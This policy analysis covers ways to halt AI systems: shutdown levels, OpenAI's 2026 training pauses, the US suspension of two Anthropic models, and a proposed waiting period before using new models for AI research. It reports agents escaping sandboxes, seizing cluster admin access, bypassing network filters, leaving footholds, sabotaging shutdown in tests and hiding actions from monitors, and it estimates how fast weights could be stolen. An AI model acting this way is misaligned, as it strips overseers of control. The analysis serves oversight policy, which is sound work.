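After an incident is discovered, someone has to decide what to switch off, from one misbehaving agent to a whole data centre. The times below are rough estimates, except for the hour for OpenAI's alerts. They cover only the time taken to carry out a decision, not the time taken to notice the problem.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps running |
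|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | An automatic monitor, the developer's staff or the user | Seconds if automatic, up to an hour if OpenAI's staff check the alert first | Other agents, and any programs the agent left on other machines |
| A model's access to tools | The developer, or a customer for its own agents | Minutes to hours | The model, which can still write text but cannot run code or use the internet |
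| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Finished models and other runs |
| A deployed model | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours | The developer's other models, and any stolen or published copies |
| A data centre | Its operator or power supplier, or a government that can compel them | Minutes to hours | Every copy stored elsewhere |

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they lose little by stopping a run and can resume it later. Cutting the power to a data centre also stops any harmless work there. The MIRI treaty would rely on such power cuts, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government each stopped something smaller than a whole data centre. In tests, many models have let people shut them down, but some have sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, so a shutdown should not depend on the model's cooperation.

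### Copies on other people's machines

Shutting a model down stops only the copies on machines the operator controls, so copies made from stolen or published weights can keep running elsewhere. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's open model for more safety tests and warned that nobody could recall the weights once they were out.

Theft can also be quicker than a shutdown. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes

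(2×10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 44 hours, which gives staff a reasonable chance of noticing and stopping it.

The thief then needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them would be just enough to hold the weights. If the thief compressed the model from two bytes per weight to one, 13 would be enough, which is below the 16-chip limit in the MIRI treaty. To stop the copy, the authorities would have to find the chips or, if the chips had licences, wait for those to expire.

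Agents can also leave programs behind on other people's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and kept a foothold there for later attacks. OpenAI could stop the agent, but it needed help from whoever ran the application to be sure that nothing remained there.

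### How OpenAI contained its agents in July

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on 19 July, but did not fully shut down the research model behind most of the damage until 25 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also means someone could switch the model back on.

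By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. An intruder with that much control can often restart what someone else has stopped. A dependable off-switch must therefore work from outside any system the agents can reach, for example by cutting the network connection or the power.

OpenAI also paused the use of other frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. The pause was a sensible first step because it removed the agents' means of attack without ending research that needed only text.

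OpenAI has since set a time limit for human decisions. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. The two steps can take an hour, which is a long time for AI agents. During the July attack, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

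OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so the extra hour would not have mattered. The estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at recognising such behaviour. METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rule about responding within 30 minutes does not help if hidden actions trigger no alert. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

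### OpenAI's training pauses

Over the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run for longer. In September, it stopped a wider range of work.

| | Two-week pause | Largest planned run | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack | The attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet |
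| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | One large reinforcement learning run | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Other research and customer products | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Apparently, customers' use of released models |
| Length | Two weeks | Until 28 August | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
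| Test for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | New safety and security requirements | Repairs after AI agents tried to escape, with better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI continued work on customer products throughout the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reports that the measures still caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the inference it checks. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure systems, so other research was delayed more.

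OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But Rodriguez (2026) points out that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Rodriguez adds that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

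OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experiments. On 20 September, another research model got onto the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates this to 2 September, but 20 September fits the 11-day pause that followed. Whichever run the agent belonged to, OpenAI's new security requirements had failed to contain it.

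OpenAI's test for resuming training in September was considerably better. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more capable model might still find a difficult one.

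OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its promise to resume only with adequate safeguards. An embedded evaluator who could approve or at least witness the restart would have made the pause much more credible.

### Anthropic's pauses and the pressure to resume

*OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Because Anthropic paused environments instead of models, it could continue safer training on the same model. This disrupts less research, but it depends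 on correctly judging in advance which tasks might encourage dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the main run that creates a new model, until January. Since the run has not started, there is no new system to shut down or contain, but the delay does not affect Anthropic's existing models.

Neither company has stopped AI development as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but says the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. OpenAI likewise promises to slow or stop work on any system it cannot adequately safeguard.

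Competition makes such promises hard to rely on. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but weakened the commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses alone will fall even further behind as AI does more of the research, because a rival might make several months' progress during a one-month pause. The 2026 pauses show that companies will accept delays of weeks after an embarrassing failure, but they are weak evidence that a company would accept a year's delay because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

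### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, without any new law. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

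Three days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

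Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The order ended access to a product but did not halt development, because it did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop training new models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government's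 order gave no details of its evidence.

The White House adviser David Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, DW reports. Fable returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

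The suspension shows that a government can quickly stop a model with hundreds of millions of users if one company under its jurisdiction holds the weights. Most customers could switch to an older model. Replacing Mythos was harder for organisations that used it to find and repair security flaws, a task at which Anthropic considered it better than any other model. Companies that build important services on a frontier model should keep a tested replacement ready, because an order like this can come without warning.

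The procedure was the greatest weakness. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Nolan says the administration is restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency, and reports that it also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Giving officials this much discretion carries the same risk of favouritism as the Sanders bill.

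There is still a case for letting governments act on weak evidence in an emergency. Suppose a suspension costs customers $30 million a day, and a dangerous flaw would cause an average of $1 billion in damage a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if there is more than a 3% chance that the flaw is dangerous. But a government that suspended models when the chance was just above 3% would be wrong about 97% of the time. It therefore makes sense to allow immediate orders that expire after a few days unless officials show their evidence to a court or an independent technical body. In the Fable case, comparing the model with its rivals early might have shortened the suspension considerably.

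### Restricting a model's access to the European market

The European Commission has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a demand.

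The Commission does not appear to have used this power to remove a model yet. The dialogue gives a company a better chance to contest mistaken evidence than Anthropic had, but it could be too slow for an emergency. Europe's power also differs in reach from the American order. A company could block European users and continue serving everyone else, because it can usually estimate a user's location much more easily than check nationality. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location, and the company could keep training the model outside Europe.

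### A legal duty to be able to stop

A developer needs to prepare in advance to carry out a shutdown that a government orders. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required this preparation. Before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and all copies and modified versions under the developer's control. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to stop large customers' work.

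The bill did not make developers responsible for shutting down copies that others had taken or downloaded. It did call for them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

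California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act do not include the full-shutdown duty. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or to run infrastructure, to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them safely. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay this requirement, which will now apply to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028. It covers the application, so stopping a recruitment tool would leave the underlying model running. The Sanders bill would let its new department order a company to disable a model, but the order would be of little use if the company had no reliable way to carry it out.

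### False alarms and drills

Automatic shutdown would be faster than any of these orders, but it would also stop harmless work. OpenAI already uses monitors that interrupt suspicious tasks on Astra. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including in long tasks that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

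A false alarm does more damage when it stops more work. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each alarm stops one agent, 100 tasks a day are delayed. If each alarm stopped a whole training run for 30 minutes, 100 separate stoppages would take 50 hours, which is more than two days. Companies should therefore let monitors stop single agents immediately, but require much stronger evidence or a human decision before stopping a training run. Even then, someone who learned what triggers the monitor could plant those triggers in web pages or documents to interrupt other people's agents.

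OpenAI's accounts of its pauses describe agents trying to break out, but not a timed shutdown drill. A useful drill would stage an escape without warning the staff on duty, measure how long they took to stop the last agent, and then check for programs or copies left on other machines. The Fable suspension was a partial rehearsal, since Anthropic had to withdraw a popular model with no notice, but it only had to close customers' access to a model that was not resisting. Stopping agents that have administrator control of the cluster they run on, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would be far harder.

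## Limiting the use of AI to build its successors: Anthropic's waiting period

OpenAI paused training in 2026 because its agents had escaped their sandboxes. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using any much more capable model to improve later ones, even if nothing had gone wrong. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which no human takes part. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

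### From assistance to full RSI

AI companies have used their models for years to write data-filtering code and run calculations more efficiently on their chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is still AI assistance, because people decide what to try and whether it has worked. In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI would make both decisions, and people might not understand any of the steps. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

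AI assistance can already create a feedback loop. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a generation of its model, and each generation makes research 25% faster. The second generation takes 96 days, the third 77 and the seventh about 31. If this continued indefinitely, all the generations together would take no more than

120 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 600 days.

Real research would run into limits before then, because experiments take time and companies have a finite number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research. There are signs that the loop has begun to speed up. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and that Anthropic has said it meets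 its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. With a 60-day wait, the company's research would always depend on models at least 60 days old, however quickly it trained new ones. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helped build another.

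### Amodei's five rules

The waiting period is the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law. Diario TI summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
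3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

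The rules would apply only to frontier developers. Amodei wants states to be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law.

The debate was already under way when the essay was published. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July 2026, and state lawmakers have called for an agreed framework. If Congress followed Amodei's advice on state powers, a state could probably require a longer wait than the federal one.

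The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the first two rules but worries that they would be ineffective. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and thezvi accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety framework for California's regulators and another for itself. The waiting period is less vulnerable to this because a number of days is easier to check than the quality of a risk assessment.

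Under a trial rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the rule an experiment and has said the wait could grow longer.

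### How much time a wait adds

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when each generation takes less time to build. If a generation takes 120 days and the company does no work on it during the wait, a 60-day wait lengthens it by 50%, to 180 days. If AI has already cut the generation to 30 days, the same wait triples it to 90 days.

During the wait, the company's staff would keep working with the previous model. Suppose a generation takes 120 days of research with the new model, and research with the previous model goes two-thirds as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company gets through 40 days' worth of that work. The rest takes another 80 days, so the generation takes 140 days in total, a delay of only 17%. The table shows how much longer a generation takes with each length of wait.

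| Wait | 120-day generation, no work during the wait | 120-day generation, previous model keeps working | 30-day generation, no work during the wait | 30-day generation, previous model keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 4% | 47% | 16% |
| 60 days | 50% | 17% | 200% | 50% |
| 90 days | 75% | 25% | 300% | 50% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are equal because the company could use the previous model to finish a 30-day generation in 45 days, before either wait ended. The 90-day wait would still slow later generations more, because the company would have to rely on older models for longer.

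The wait causes little delay if the new model is only slightly better at research than the previous one, but the delay is close to the larger figures if the new model is the first that can do research unaided. The rule would therefore slow companies most at the point Amodei is most worried about.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates from a more detailed model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run causes a delay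 of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

### Which models have to wait

Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's proposal covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid the rule by improving a model gradually. Ten improvements of 5% each make a model 63% better on whatever scale the agency uses, though no single step looks significant. The agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait.

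Developers also save copies of a model during training, and the later copies may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training. A rule written this way should also explicitly forbid using these saved copies for research.

If a company sold its new model during the waiting period, a rival could use the model for AI research before the company's own researchers were allowed to. Amodei's wording seems broad enough to forbid such use, but the company would have to detect it. Delaying the sale would be simpler but would make the rule far more expensive.

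### Thresholds, compute caps and bans

Under the Institute for Progress (IFP) plan mentioned earlier, companies would move resources to safer work only once automated AI research passed a set threshold. They would not have to move anything if automation stalled, and they may find it easier to accept a limit that does not yet apply to them. But somebody has to notice in time that a company has passed the threshold. METR needed twelve weeks to study the pace of Anthropic's research, and a company that produced a new generation of models every 30 days would complete almost three generations in that time. A waiting period requires only a decision about each new model, not a measurement of the whole company.

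Amodei's fifth rule, on capability thresholds, goes further than a waiting period because it could stop a company from training a model at all. Unlike a cap on compute, it would not restrict harmless research. But regulators would need reliable tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Amodei has welcomed the proposal as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity would make models easier to compare, but a regulator would still have to decide which score indicated a dangerous model.

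Westover and Sheffield think this approach is bound to fail because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to relying on thresholds alone, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply to a much more capable model even if it passed every test.

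Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through the period of rapid, AI-driven progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A cap that severe would burden a company much more than a 60-day wait, and auditors would have to check how it used all its compute. The two rules could work together. The wait is weaker than it looks mainly because the previous model can do research during it, and the cap would limit that research.

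Governments could also ban automated AI research altogether. Scher suggests one possible rule for an international agreement, under which code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be a poor programmer, so the rule would also end a major commercial use of AI. Scher adds that testers cannot yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, so a model could score below the set level and still be good at research. Amodei's rule would let people keep using AI for research after each wait, so it would sacrifice less but would only slow the loop.

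### How a breach would come to light

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company follows the 14-day rule. According to the post, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but does not commit anyone to checking the 14-day wait or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. METR's embedded team probably has enough access to check compliance.

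A company that wanted to comply could let only approved safety staff use the new model during the wait, and log every request. Requests from other teams would be an obvious sign of a breach, as would the new model's output in the code or training data of its successor. An automatic alarm could detect an unauthorised account within minutes. Under the trial, however, only Anthropic could stop the work. Amodei's law would let the government block internal use as well, but he wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, which could take longer than the wait.

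Access records are less helpful if an approved user breaks the rule. A safety researcher could ask the new model for a better training method, write the answer in a notebook and pass it to a colleague. No check on power or compute would detect this, because producing 1,000 tokens with a trillion-weight model takes only about 2×10^15 operations, or five seconds on one H100 at the rate in the first worked example.

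The conversation would still be in the server's records, but an inspector would have to find it. Suppose the safety staff send a million requests during the wait, and the inspector reads 3,000 of them at random. If 1,000 of the million are really capabilities work, the inspector has a 95% chance of reading at least one of those. If only one is, the chance is 0.3%. A company that let a new model do most of its research would send far more than one such request, so inspectors could miss a valuable hint and still detect anything close to full RSI, as long as the company kept honest records.

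### Restricting research across borders

Scher, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, studies the harder problem of how governments could verify an international ban on certain AI research when a country or company is trying to hide that research. He lists 28 possible methods, from whistleblower rewards to automatic review of code.

Small experiments are the hardest to find. According to an analysis Scher cites, around half of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. At the rate used earlier, eight H100s do that much work in less than four days. Eight chips is half the MIRI treaty's registration threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

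Larger experiments are easier to detect. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its ideas. It might try to do its large training runs openly, on monitored chips. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for such runs and look for undeclared new methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them on the largest clusters.

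Governments could also detect AI research through the people doing it. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter most to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence services to watch and for officials to interview. Researchers usually keep records, because it is hard to do good work without them, so a search warrant could reveal past experiments. Governments could pay for tips as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

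Automation would weaken this human evidence. A secret project today needs experts as well as chips, but once AI systems can do the research, chips and a copy of a capable model may be enough. As a project gets closer to full RSI, fewer people can report it. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and they would become more dangerous once models could work in them without human help.

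Monitoring is more promising at declared companies. Software could screen prompts and code for forbidden research and show inspectors only the suspicious cases. Reading an AI agent's messages also raises fewer privacy objections than reading an employee's. But the screening software would probably be an AI model, and Scher warns that someone might trick it or that it might try to sabotage the checks.

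### Safety work that improves the next model

Scher deliberately leaves open which research governments should ban, so his methods do not settle what a company may do under the safety exemption. For example, Anthropic is reviewing its training data to improve the alignment of its next model. If a newly trained model did this review during its 14-day wait, it might remove examples that teach dishonesty, but also mistakes that make a model worse at mathematics. The successor would then be both safer and more capable.

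A strict rule would let the new model study risks during the wait but keep everything it produced out of its successor's training. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, because they would only have to trace the model's output, not guess anyone's intentions. But the rule would delay some of the most useful safety work, since a discovery about alignment does little good until someone applies it to a model.

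A reasonable compromise would let companies apply such work early if an outside evaluator approved it first. The evaluator could ask for a comparison of two small models, one trained on the original data and one on the revised data. The company could use the revised data if it mainly improved honesty, but would have to wait if it also made the model much better at programming. Tests on small models do not always predict what happens in a large one, but they would be better evidence than the company's own description of the project.

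### Too short or too restrictive

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that an AI takeover is six generations away, which he thinks may be too hopeful. Six 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days, even if nobody made progress during them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also objects to the longer legal wait, and says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

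Amodei can reply that the trial is a first step and that an agency could extend the legal wait substantially. Lifland, who wants much longer waits, still thinks the 14-day version is useful practice, which is probably the best argument for it. A company that has never kept a model away from its own researchers will find problems in two weeks that it would otherwise first find under a legal deadline. But the critics are right that the effect is small. If making powerful AI safe takes years, as Lifland expects, two extra months are far from enough.

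Häggström also criticises Amodei for calling for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days while committing Anthropic to only 14. Competition explains the difference, since Amodei describes even a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Whether one agrees depends largely on whether one expects a more careless company to take Anthropic's place.

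Others think Amodei's rules would slow companies too much. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in August 2026 that an earlier plan for federal testing would create a "DMV for AI", with models queuing for approval as drivers do at an American licensing office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts the remark. The warning is fair for Amodei's second rule, because an understaffed agency could delay releases for months. It applies much less to the waiting period, whose initial length is fixed and which does not by itself stop a company from selling its model. It applies more to the agency's power to extend the wait, which Congress could limit by requiring the agency to give reasons for each extension.

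### China and smaller competitors

Sacks also predicted that China would win if the United States adopted the testing plan, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and secret algorithms from theft, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

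Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a legal wait delayed automated research by about two months, as Lifland estimates, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down at all. The United States could accept a delay of that length, especially with tighter export controls, but not the several years that Lifland considers necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

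Some critics suspect the rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, but a company trying to reach the frontier would eventually face the same testing costs as Anthropic and have much less money to cover them.

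The waiting period is the part of the plan least likely to have this effect, because it would hold back companies with new, much more capable models and give those behind them time to catch up. If the agency compared each model with the same company's previous one, a challenger making rapid progress would also have to wait, even if its model was still worse than Anthropic's. Comparing each model with the best in the industry would avoid this, but companies behind the frontier could then automate their research without waiting.

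### Whether Anthropic will support the law

Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting his bill to ban superintelligence. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already dismissed an earlier Anthropic call for a coordinated slowdown, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

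Some evidence supports this suspicion. In October 2026, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft contained nothing like a waiting period, and it would have overridden some state laws that Amodei now wants to keep. An Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would change the language on state laws.

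Amodei has since promised that one of his top priorities will be passing as much of the five-part plan as possible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, agrees with much of the essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong rules in practice. He proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
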